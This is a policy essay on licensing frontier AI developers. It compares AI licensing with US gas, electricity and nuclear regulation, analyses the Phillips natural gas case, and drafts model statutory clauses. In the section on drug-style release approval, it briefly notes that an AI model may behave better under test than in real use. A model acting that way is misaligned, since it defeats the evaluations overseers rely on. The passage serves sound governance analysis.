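# Licensing frontier AI developers: how far an agency's authority reaches, and what energy regulation teaches about exemptions

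## What a license is, and why energy regulation is the comparison

A license is permission from a public authority that a person or company needs to do something legally. In the United States, drivers, doctors, banks and nuclear power plants all need one. Since 2023, some legislators and researchers have proposed licensing frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Frontier developer" has no settled legal definition, and legislators define it differently in almost every bill.

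In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released a framework for AI legislation. They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, which had heard from witnesses at OpenAI, other companies and universities. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), opens by calling for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with that body if they build sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would have to run programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according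 to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, but Congress has not passed a licensing law of this kind.

The senators switch between "register" and "license", which is harmless in a blueprint but would be a serious fault in a statute. Registration only requires a company to hand over information, whereas a licensing agency can refuse the company a license.

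### A license and its neighbors

A requirement's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a license. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that sets the procedures of federal agencies, defines "license" very broadly. In the text on the National Archives website, *Administrative Procedure Act*, the definition covers permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships, even statutory exemptions, "or other form of permission". Under that last phrase, a requirement is a license if the activity is unlawful without the agency's consent and the agency may withhold that consent. A drafter therefore can't avoid the Act's rules on licensing by choosing a milder word.

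A driver's license is a familiar example. The state tests people before letting them drive, and driving without a license is an offense even if nobody gets hurt. The AI industry is already subject to one form of licensing, under export controls. A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs the Commerce Department's approval before it ships them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House committee chairman released records in November 2026 showing approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

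Licenses for frontier AI developers are still hypothetical. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how they might work. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where models are trained, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it to customers. The regulator would attach conditions to these licenses, such as security against theft of the model, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring after release.

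Registration, by contrast, only puts a name on a list. A new business files its name and address with the state, and the clerk has no power to judge whether the business is a good idea. An AI example comes from a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under it, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators of AI models would register with the Commerce Department. (Whether the department could turn an evaluator away would decide whether this is really registration.)

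A reporting rule requires someone to tell an authority about an event, but the activity itself stays lawful. Doctors, for example, must report cases of measles. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, under one of the state laws covered in Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules. An audit goes further, because an outsider checks whether a company does what the rules require. Accountants audit companies that sell shares to the public every year, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance from 2028.

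Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, such as the organic label on food. The statement may come from an agency, a private body or the company itself. For example, under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, executives of AI companies would certify their companies' safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Certification becomes licensing when the law forbids anyone to go ahead without the certificate, as in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers as one possible pattern for AI.

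A stop order halts an activity already under way, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out. The bill would also license the independent organizations that assess developers, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains, but developers would not need a license.

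If the agency is idle or overloaded, a license requirement keeps the model off the market, while a system of stop orders leaves it in use until an official has gathered enough evidence to act. A license requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a slow licensing office holds up harmless products along with dangerous ones, and Smith warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few large companies. A stop order helps only if the agency learns of the danger in time. It comes too late if a rival state has already stolen the model from a badly secured data center during training.

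The same reasoning separates licensing from liability, the rule that whoever causes harm must pay for it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can make good the harm afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe. That is a sound reason for some control before the fact, but it does not by itself justify a license, since mandatory testing and a quick stop order also act before the worst happens. A license is only as good as the test an applicant has to pass, and Smith, an advocate of licensing, conceded in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy.

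### US law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Several bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but there is no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The existing federal arrangements are voluntary, and a handful of states have laws on reporting and audits. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. On September 29 the heads of six AI and chip companies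 signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. At a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the president prefers what he calls "self-policing".

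Some observers think licensing has already arrived indirectly. In June the administration used an export order to restrict Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme, and Conner uses the same phrase in his title. The phrase fits the export order better than the request, because export law contains a true license requirement and an order under it can make a shipment unlawful. A request to OpenAI cannot do that, though it might be unwise for a company to refuse. The group's own complaint was that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. One of its conditions for a federal law is a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model's deployment.

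### The parts of a licensing statute

An agency's jurisdiction is the range of persons, activities and places over which a statute gives it power. The clause that creates this power is called the grant of authority. The grant in the Natural Gas Act of 1938 gave the Federal Power Commission (FPC), then the federal regulator of gas and electricity, authority over the interstate transportation of natural gas and its interstate sale for resale. The FPC could therefore regulate a pipeline from Texas to Chicago, while Illinois kept authority over the gas bills of Chicago households.

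An exemption removes from an agency's jurisdiction something that its grant of authority would otherwise cover. The Natural Gas Act exempts the "production or gathering" of gas, where gathering means collecting gas from many wells into one line. This wording allowed a long dispute over whether a producer's sale to a pipeline was exempt as production or covered as an interstate sale for resale.

Congress writes an exemption into the statute and the agency has to respect it, whereas a waiver is the agency's own decision to excuse one applicant from a rule that still binds everyone else. The FAA, for example, grants waivers to drone operators who want to fly outside its standard limits. In an AI statute, Congress might exempt university laboratories outright, or it might let the agency waive a particular test for a particular model. Waivers are more flexible, but every company has a reason to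 request one, and someone has to read each request.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it can be broad or narrow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a June 2026 discussion draft, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models. That preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that a reworked FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one.

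Exemption and preemption need to be considered together, because if Congress exempts an activity from the federal license and also forbids the states to regulate it, no one regulates it. This is called a regulatory gap. Federal energy regulation began because of a similar gap, though that one had a different cause.

### How the United States regulates gas, electricity and nuclear power

Gas and electricity reach customers through pipes and wires. A second set of pipes under the same street costs about as much as the first and adds little for anyone. A company that has built its network can undercut a newcomer until the newcomer gives up, then charge what it likes. Economists call this a natural monopoly. In nineteenth-century America, gas works made gas from coal and sold it close by, and cities generally accepted the monopoly and controlled the price. When pipelines began to link towns,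 state commissions took over price control.

This arrangement did not work for pipelines that crossed state lines. Several states tried to regulate them between 1911 and 1928, but the Supreme Court held that the Constitution reserved interstate commerce to Congress, which had passed no law regulating the pipelines. For years, nobody regulated the prices they charged. Congress introduced federal regulation of interstate electricity in 1935 and interstate gas in 1938, after the Federal Trade Commission had reported on the market power of the gas companies.

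The FPC, which Congress had created in 1920 to oversee hydroelectric dams, now had two main tools. One was the certificate of public convenience and necessity, an official finding that the public needs a proposed pipeline or service. Despite its name it is a license: a company that needs a certificate and lacks one may not build. The other was the regulated rate, a price that the commission approves. In its traditional form the calculation starts from cost:

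allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a hypothetical pipeline company has $100 million invested, an allowed return of 8 percent, and $12 million a year in operating costs, depreciation and taxes. It may collect $20 million a year. If it carries 50 million units of gas a year, the rate is 40 cents a unit. Most of the argument in a rate case is about the inputs, such as which expenses were necessary and what return investors need.

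In 1977 Congress replaced the FPC with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent body within the new Department of Energy. FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales of gas and electricity, and approves interstate gas pipelines. Since 2005 it has also enforced reliability standards for the grid. The states still regulate most retail prices.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, licenses civilian reactors for safety and has no authority over the price of their electricity. According to Mark and Scher, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it, and the plant must have features that prevent accidents.

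### How far the comparison holds

The FPC and FERC mainly regulated prices, whereas the proposals for AI licensing aim to prevent rare and severe harm. Gas overcharges are frequent, visible and small for each customer. Every bill gives the regulator new evidence, and it can correct a misjudged rate the next year, sometimes with refunds. Anthropic's draft would let a court halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that the incident reports leading AI companies have recently disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread loss of life. An AI regulator would therefore have very few past cases to learn from.

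A small and uncertain chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy, as an essay in the magazine Resources argues, drawing on the climate economist Martin Weitzman. But the essay's lessons from energy are about local benefits, public revenue and displaced workers, so they don't help with designing a license.

The pipeline certificate also limited entry on purpose. Under the 1938 Act, a company needed one to build into a market that another pipeline already served, since a duplicate line would waste money. Frontier AI, by contrast, has several rival developers, and few people who favor licensing want fewer of them, so a barrier to entry would be a drawback of licensing AI.

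Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison. Mark and Scher liken reactor safety features to measures such as air-gapping, which means keeping a system off outside networks, and protection against exfiltration, the theft or escape of a model's files. The permit to build and the later permit to operate also resemble separate approvals for training and release. But engineers can calculate the heat and pressure in a reactor before anyone builds it, while Smith observes that AI developers still discover new capabilities and safety problems after release. A reactor also stays in one place, whereas a developer can publish a model's files for anyone to download, and revoking the license will not remove the copies people have made. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for such a fast-moving field.

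Gas and electricity regulation can teach us more about how a statute works than about what its goal should be. Some problems arise in both energy and AI. Judges have to decide what a grant of authority covers. Companies near the edge of an exemption have money at stake in how officials read it, and will organize themselves to fit. An agency that must decide cases one by one can fall years behind. Energy regulation has a long, well-documented record on these questions, while AI regulation has almost none.

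Energy regulation's lessons about setting prices mostly don't apply to AI, because hardly anyone proposes that a federal agency set what developers charge for their models. Jayapal's framework comes closest to utility law. It would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so that the owners of chips and data centers could not control the models that depend on them. Gas and power regulators faced much the same problem with companies that owned the pipelines or wires and also sold the gas or power they carried, so the history of economic regulation in energy would also be relevant to a proposal like this.

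## Writing the grant of authority: the natural gas producers' case

For well over a decade, the FPC read a sentence in the Natural Gas Act of 1938 to mean that independent gas producers could charge interstate pipelines whatever they liked. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the same sentence, which Congress had not changed, required the FPC to regulate those prices. Anyone drafting a licensing law for AI developers will have to write a similar sentence, covering one activity and exempting a closely related one.

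### Section 1(b)

The sentence is section 1(b) of the Act. Its first half grants authority by applying the Act to the interstate transportation of natural gas, to "the sale in interstate commerce of natural gas for resale", and to companies that do either. The second half, which begins "but shall not apply", excludes any other transportation or sale, local distribution and its facilities, and "the production or gathering of natural gas". The version now in force, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also covers imports and exports but is otherwise the same.

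Section 1(b) mattered because of two other provisions. One defined a "natural-gas company" as anyone engaged in the interstate transportation of gas or its interstate sale for resale. The other gave the FPC power over those companies' rates. A producer that met the definition would therefore have to justify its prices to the FPC.

Each item in the grant is a separate source of power. In 1972, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FPC could regulate how pipelines cut deliveries to their direct customers in a shortage. Those customers were not buying gas for resale, but the FPC's power over transportation covered the cuts.

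Congress did not say which half of section 1(b) prevails when an activity fits both, as a producer's sale to a pipeline arguably does.

### Phillips and its gas

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Wisconsin* (1954). Phillips was a large oil company that also produced, gathered, processed and sold natural gas. It counted as an "independent" producer because it neither ran an interstate pipeline to consumer markets nor had an affiliate that did. It sold gas to five interstate pipeline companies, which resold it to consumers and local distributors in 14 states. Phillips produced about half of this gas itself and bought the rest from other producers.

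The physical layout matters because much of the case depended on where gathering stops. Gas flowed from the wells through a network of increasingly large pipes to one of 12 processing plants, which removed impurities and saleable by-products. It then went through an outlet pipe, at most a few hundred feet long, to a delivery point where Phillips sold it to a pipeline company. Seven of the nine networks in the case lay within a single state, and the other two extended into both Texas and Oklahoma.

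In October 1948 the FPC opened an investigation into whether Phillips was a natural-gas company and, if so, whether its rates were unreasonable. After long hearings the commission decided that Phillips was not one, so it never examined the rates. A federal appeals court reversed that decision. The FPC then joined Phillips and the gas-producing states of Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico in asking the Supreme Court to confirm that it lacked the power to regulate Phillips's rates. Wisconsin and the cities of Milwaukee, Detroit and Kansas City, whose residents burned the gas, opposed them. The FPC lost five to three, with Justice Robert Jackson taking no part.

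So an agency can't keep its jurisdiction small by declining to use it. If the grant covers an activity, the people the law protects can sue to make the agency regulate it. Legislators take a risk when they leave a clause vague because they trust the agency's first head to apply it sensibly.

### How the majority reached its result

Justice Sherman Minton wrote for the majority. Phillips and its allies conceded that the company made interstate sales of gas for resale. They had little choice, because the U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Interstate Natural Gas Co., Inc. v. Federal Power Commission* (1947) that a sale can be interstate before the gas crosses a state line if the gas is already on its way. The outcome of *Phillips* therefore depended on the second half of section 1(b).

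Phillips argued that its sales were part of "production or gathering". Minton answered that gathering ended before the sale. He read the phrase as covering physical activities and the wells, pipes and other property that companies use for them. Phillips wanted it to cover the *business* of production and gathering, which naturally includes selling the product, and some witnesses had told the FPC that the industry used "gathering" that way. Minton thought the Court's earlier decisions ruled out this reading.

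He relied most on the 1947 case. Interstate Natural Gas had 110 wells in northern Louisiana and sold gas in the field to three pipeline companies. The FPC, which was then asserting its power, had ordered rate cuts worth $596,320 a year. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FPC's jurisdiction and said that exceptions to the grant in section 1(b) "are to be strictly construed". Under such a rule, a company that claims an exemption has to fit clearly inside it, and the regulator has jurisdiction in doubtful cases.

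Just before stating that rule, Chief Justice Fred Vinson conceded that the FPC has no jurisdiction over a sale that occurs during production and gathering and is so tied up with them that federal rates would substantially interfere with state regulation. His only condition was that such a conflict "must be clearly shown". In a footnote, he also declined to decide whether the FPC had been right to leave independent producers alone in earlier cases. The FPC based its *Phillips* ruling on Vinson's concession, in nearly his own words, and found that federal rates would interfere with the producing states' rules. Minton replied that federal jurisdiction was not supposed to vary from state to state with the amount of local regulation or local opposition. That makes sense as policy, but it leaves very little of Vinson's concession.

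Minton next argued from the word "or" in the Act, which covers companies that transport gas *or* sell it for resale. If Congress had wanted to regulate only pipelines, it could have written "transportation" alone, or "transportation and sale". A New York utility regulator had proposed such wording to the House committee, which rejected it. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act was only about pipelines, but a weaker one to the claim about the exemption, because "or" still has a use even if the second half of the sentence excludes producers' sales. It covers a dealer who buys gas that others have gathered and sells it to a pipeline.

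Minton next considered the Act's purpose, which was to fill the gap left when the Court barred the states from regulating interstate wholesale prices. A lawyer for the state utility commissioners had asked for wording that would cover "all intercompany sales of natural gas at wholesale", and the final Act uses his wording almost exactly. Phillips pointed out that by 1950 the Court was letting states set minimum prices for gas in the field, so the gap had partly closed. Minton held that the relevant gap was the one people believed existed when Congress passed the Act, and that later decisions could not shrink the FPC's power.

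The majority's best evidence, cited in a footnote, was a report in which the House committee wrote that the excluding words "are not actually necessary", because nobody could fairly think that the grant covered production or gathering. The committee kept the words because earlier bills had contained them, and it did not want anyone to argue that dropping them had widened the Act. If the committee was right, the words "production or gathering" in the second half of section 1(b) only restate where the grant in the first half stops, and are not a true exemption. They therefore can't remove sales for resale, which the first half covers.

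The committee's remark has a weakness, though. Its members may have found the words unnecessary because they assumed that the grant already excluded a producer's sales in the field. The same report contains evidence against that assumption, since its example of a sale the states could not regulate is one "by producing companies to distributing companies". But Phillips sold to pipelines, not distributors, and the dissenters used that difference in their argument.

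The majority gave little weight to the FPC's own view of its powers. Minton doubted that the commission had been consistent and added that "even consistent error is still error". He also noted that bills to exempt independent producers had repeatedly failed in Congress, and he refused to create that exemption by interpreting the statute.

### Frankfurter's missing sentence

Justice Felix Frankfurter joined the majority and wrote separately. He thought the Court should read section 1(b) as though it included a sentence from the House and Senate committee reports, stating that the Act's purpose was to occupy the field in which the states could not act. Frankfurter accepted that the Court might no longer agree with the decisions that had barred the states from that field. He considered this irrelevant because Congress had built those decisions into the Act and used them to define the FPC's jurisdiction.

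His argument is the shortest route to the majority's result, but it is also a criticism of the drafting, because Congress never enacted the sentence he found decisive. The Act's opening statement of purpose, section 1(a), as it stands in the U.S. Code, declares only that federal regulation of the transportation and sale of gas is necessary in the public interest. If Congress had added a line there about the gap, the Act would have made clear in 1938 what the Court announced sixteen years later.

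### The dissents

Justice William O. Douglas thought that the sale fitted both halves of section 1(b), so the text did not settle the case and the justices had to choose, "and the choice is not an easy one". He gave two reasons for choosing the exemption. The first was that the FPC had ruled in 1940 that it had no power over a producer much like Phillips, when its members still knew the background of the Act at first hand.

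His second reason was that regulating prices would involve the FPC in production and gathering. A cost-based rate depends on a company's expenses and invested capital, and for a gas business like Phillips's, nearly all of both go into those two activities. The FPC would have to value the wells and gathering pipes and judge what Phillips spent on running them. The price it set would influence how much gas companies produced, which old wells they kept going and where they looked for new ones. Douglas concluded that such regulation "largely nullifies the exemption granted by Congress".

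Minton never really answered this argument. He observed that a producer's price affects consumers in the same way whether or not the producer belongs to a pipeline company, which is true but doesn't explain what is left of the exemption. The other dissent, by Justice Tom Clark, contains a better answer. Clark listed the existing state rules on gas fields, including rules on spacing wells, sharing output among them and abandoning them. The majority's reading left much of that list to the states, so the exemption was not empty. But Douglas was right that control over price is the strongest control over an industry, and the exemption no longer protected producers from it. *Deep South Oil Company of Texas v. Federal Power Commission* records that in September 1955 the FPC confirmed that three oil companies, Shell and Humble Oil among them, were natural-gas companies because of their sales. Producers'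 cases soon arrived faster than the commission could decide them.

Clark, whom Justice Harold Burton joined, argued more firmly from the text. He divided the industry into production and gathering, interstate transmission, and local distribution, and put Phillips entirely in the first part. If the exemption covered only physical things, he wrote, the states would be left to regulate "a mass of empty pipe, vacant processing plants" and hollow wells.

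Clark's historical evidence was stronger than his rhetoric. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation, which had prompted the Act, found that pipelines were overcharging local distributors. It found no such abuse by independent producers, who were if anything victims of the pipelines. The court decisions that created the gap involved companies that both produced and transported what they sold. In 1936 the FPC's solicitor, Dozier DeVane, had told a House subcommittee that an earlier version of the bill did "not attempt to regulate the gathering rates or the gathering business". Minton dismissed this testimony because the earlier bill covered only transportation in high-pressure mains and the companies engaged in it. Clark replied that in 1949 the Court had treated the same testimony as authoritative.

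Clark was less convincing on the 1947 case. He said that Interstate Natural Gas was really a middleman, because other producers had already gathered about 42 percent of its gas before selling it to the company. Phillips also bought about half of its gas from others, though it gathered that gas itself. That difference is a weak basis for deciding whether an industry falls under federal jurisdiction.

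Minton was probably right about what Congress wrote, although Clark probably gave the better account of what worried Congress in the 1930s. A legislature can write a law broader than the abuse that prompted it, and the phrase "sale … for resale" is broad. For a drafter, who was right matters less than the fact that eight justices split five to three over one sentence, after companies had signed long-term contracts for a decade and a half based on one reading of it.

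### Can a drafter still count on strict reading?

An AI agency can no longer safely assume that courts will read a loosely worded exemption narrowly and decide doubtful cases in its favor. In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that entitles most workers to overtime pay but exempts any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" who mainly sells or services cars. The court had to decide whether the exemption also covered service advisors, the employees who greet customers and sell them repairs. A lower court had read the exemption narrowly, as courts had done with that law for decades. The Supreme Court rejected that approach by five votes to four. It held that the exemption deserved a "fair reading" because nothing in the text called for a narrow one, and the advisors lost their overtime. In a passage that the HR Policy Association quotes, Justice Clarence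 Thomas wrote that narrow reading rests on the "flawed premise" that a law pursues its purpose "at all costs".

Although *Encino* was about overtime, its reasoning would fit most regulatory statutes. A more recent case shows how unpredictable the results can be. The Federal Arbitration Act makes courts enforce agreements to settle disputes privately, but exempts the employment contracts of transport workers "engaged in" interstate commerce. In May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a worker can qualify for this exemption without crossing a state line or handling a vehicle that does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers* (2026). The worker collected baked goods from a warehouse in Colorado and drove them to shops in the same state. In the 1947 gas case, the Court used similar reasoning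 to widen a regulator's power rather than an exemption, counting a local step as interstate because it was part of a longer journey. The Court had read the arbitration exemption narrowly in 2001, and the 2026 decision was its fourth on the subject in ten years.

A court that reasons this way would still accept some of Minton's steps. The justices in *Encino* also said that "or" is "almost always disjunctive", and a judge today could still find that in ordinary English a sale is not gathering. The strict-reading rule and the committee report would probably count for less. A drafter who wants exemptions read narrowly should therefore say so in the statute, since the justices in *Encino* decided the point on the absence of any such instruction. Ideally, the drafter would also specify which clause prevails when an activity fits both.

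### A drafting example

Suppose that a bill contains this clause, with "frontier model" defined elsewhere:

> (a) No person may release a frontier model without a license.
>
> (b) This Act does not apply to research or development.

It looks sensible and has the same structure as section 1(b). The first example is a developer that trains a frontier model and never lets anyone outside the company use it. Its staff use the model to write software, manage the firm's investments and design the next model.

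The agency would probably have no power over this company. *Phillips* doesn't help it, because the majority there only had to decide whether an exemption took away something that the grant admittedly covered, and here the doubt is whether the grant covers the model at all. To release something ordinarily means to let it out, and the company has kept this model inside. Reading exemptions strictly doesn't widen a grant. The agency could argue from purpose, since thieves can steal a model that nobody outside uses, and a model can do damage from inside a company. It might even argue that Congress had no reason to exempt research unless "release" meant more than publication. (The House committee of 1937 kept its unnecessary words to prevent an argument of this type.) A judge could accept these arguments, but a legislature should not rely on that. If the bill's sponsors wanted to control the most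 capable models wherever they are in use, they have failed, and they may not learn this until a court rules.

Suppose a developer supplies its model to a cloud company under contract, and the cloud company sells subscriptions to the public. The developer could argue in its defense that only the cloud company has released the model. It could also argue that supplying the model is the last stage of development, since it will study how customers use the model and improve it every few weeks.

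*Phillips* helps against the second defense. By analogy with gathering, development ends before the sale, and a developer can't enlarge the exemption by calling its whole business "development". The comparison is imperfect because gas reached the end of an outlet pipe, and in the 1947 case nothing was left to gather by the time of the sale. Software has no comparable endpoint, since developers go on changing a model after customers have it. If the company called its product a "research preview", a court that gives exemptions a fair reading might well agree that this was research. The court would then face Douglas's problem of an activity that fits both halves of the clause.

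*Phillips* is of limited help against the first defense. The Natural Gas Act explicitly covered sales "for resale", so the company couldn't escape regulation by selling to pipelines. The invented clause only says "release", and it is unclear whether that includes handing a model to one business customer. If it doesn't, the cloud company needs the license and would have to answer for a training process it never saw.

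Here is a version that settles these questions:

> (a) A developer may not do any of the following with a frontier model unless it holds a license for that model:
>
> (1) put the model to internal use;
>
> (2) give another person access to the model, with or without payment, directly or through a reseller; or
>
> (3) give another person a copy of the model's files.
>
> (b) "Internal use" means use by the developer, its affiliates or its contractors for any purpose except training or testing that same model.
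>
> (c) A reseller does not need a license of its own, but it may not sell access to a frontier model whose developer lacks one.
>
> (d) A developer does not need a license to train or test a frontier model, or to let an agency-approved evaluator test it. No other act listed in subsection (a) counts as training or testing, even if the developer learns from it.
>
> (e) The agency may require, as a condition of a license, that the developer test the model during training and keep records of the training. It may not otherwise regulate training.

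The company that keeps its model in-house now needs a license as soon as it uses the model for real work, including work on the next model, because the definition of internal use excludes only the training and testing of "that same model". A legislature that finds this too intrusive could keep the definition but replace the first item in the list with "a developer does not need a license for internal use". Either rule is defensible, but the original clause did not choose between them.

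A developer that sells through a reseller also needs a license, so it can't escape the requirement by putting another company between itself and the public. The reseller only has to check that the developer has a license. This check also helps when the developer is abroad and the reseller is in the United States, because the agency can reach the reseller more easily.

The clause allows access for approved evaluators because an earlier draft was circular. A developer would have needed a license before giving anyone access, and an outside test before getting a license, so it could never have applied. Under the next sentence of the clause, an activity that looks like both research and release, such as a research preview with a million users, counts as release. Section 1(b) left this kind of overlap for the courts to resolve.

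The last subsection, (e), deals with Douglas's objection, which applies to AI as much as to gas. An agency that decides whether a company may sell its product can strongly influence how the company makes it. If the statute only exempted research, developers could refuse to hand over training records because research was outside the agency's authority. The agency could also attach conditions to licenses until it was in effect directing the research. Subsection (e) lets the agency demand only tests and records. If the legislature also wants the agency to control how developers secure their models against theft during training, it has to add that power here.

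## Choosing what is licensed and setting the threshold

The clause drafted above requires a license for each frontier model but leaves "frontier model" to be defined elsewhere. Whoever writes that definition has to make two choices, and careful exemptions can't make up for getting either one wrong. The first is what the license attaches to, which could be a data center, a training run, a released model or the company itself. The second is the threshold, a number that separates those who need a license from those who don't.

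### Computing clusters

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, and Smith's scheme starts by licensing the owner of the data center. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this hardware attractive to regulate because it is expensive, hard to hide and comes from very few suppliers. He thinks a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did and draw about five gigawatts, roughly the output of the largest nuclear plants. Under one proposed method, auditors could also check for secret training by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job would fail to respond in time, so the auditor would learn whether it was in use but not what it was computing.

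The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some proposals for international agreements set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one that would regulate any cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and another that starts at 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about a hundred H100s can reach at full speed.

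Licensing clusters lets the agency oversee preparations for training before there is a model. But the license holder may be a cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rents and little about the customer's model. The agency would also have to license owners whose clusters are used for work unrelated to frontier AI. Cluster licensing works less well for computing at run time, when customers use a finished model. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers can spread this work over many sites, whereas training benefits from a single large one.

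### Training runs

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the early case for licensing development as well as release. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper notes that models can be stolen before release, that developers first use them internally and try them out on contract workers, and that some will never go on general sale. It also cites precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors.

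Belfield describes how approval could develop in stages. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would have to convince a regulator that the run was acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already write arguments of this kind, called safety cases.

When the developer applies for this license, however, the model doesn't exist yet, so officials can inspect the locks, the staff and the testing plan but can't test the model. A license for training therefore works best as a security license. Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licensing for the most dangerous activities, and they thought it could overburden developers of 2023 systems.

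### Releases, and the comparison with drugs

The usual model for licensing releases is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies have a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to do it the regulator's way. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

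They then list the conditions that make this possible for drugs, and find most of them weak or missing in AI. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software, and either change may alter its risks. It is therefore unclear when a modified model becomes a new one that needs approval. Regulators also can't easily pool evidence from thousands of slightly different versions of a model, the way they can from thousands of patients taking the same drug.

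Testing is a worse problem. Drug regulators know that many medicines harm the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how likely it is. Nobody has comparable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell recall that the financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, so the regulator can see that one is taking place, but an AI developer can test in private and keep the results to itself.

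Even the FDA has less influence over companies once it has approved their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. An AI agency that licenses a release on the promise of later tests should expect many of those tests to be unfinished years later.

### Companies

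Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the law to the few large companies at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States. Their precedents are banking and insurance, where products change quickly and a failure inside the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. (Once a drug has left the factory, little that the manufacturer does can make it riskier.)

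Their best argument for a company-wide license concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A spy may steal an important algorithm, or a company may quietly abolish its safety committee. One model may be a skilled autonomous agent without secret knowledge about pathogens, while a weaker model at the same company contains that knowledge, and the danger comes from using them together. A company-wide license can cover all of these risks. The definition of a new model also matters less, because the company can report at fixed intervals on whatever it has found in any of its systems.

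Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach would suit anything from disclosure rules to nuclear-style supervision, and they don't argue for licensing or any other option. A company license would also force an agency that objects to one model to threaten the company's whole business, unless the license sets conditions for individual models.

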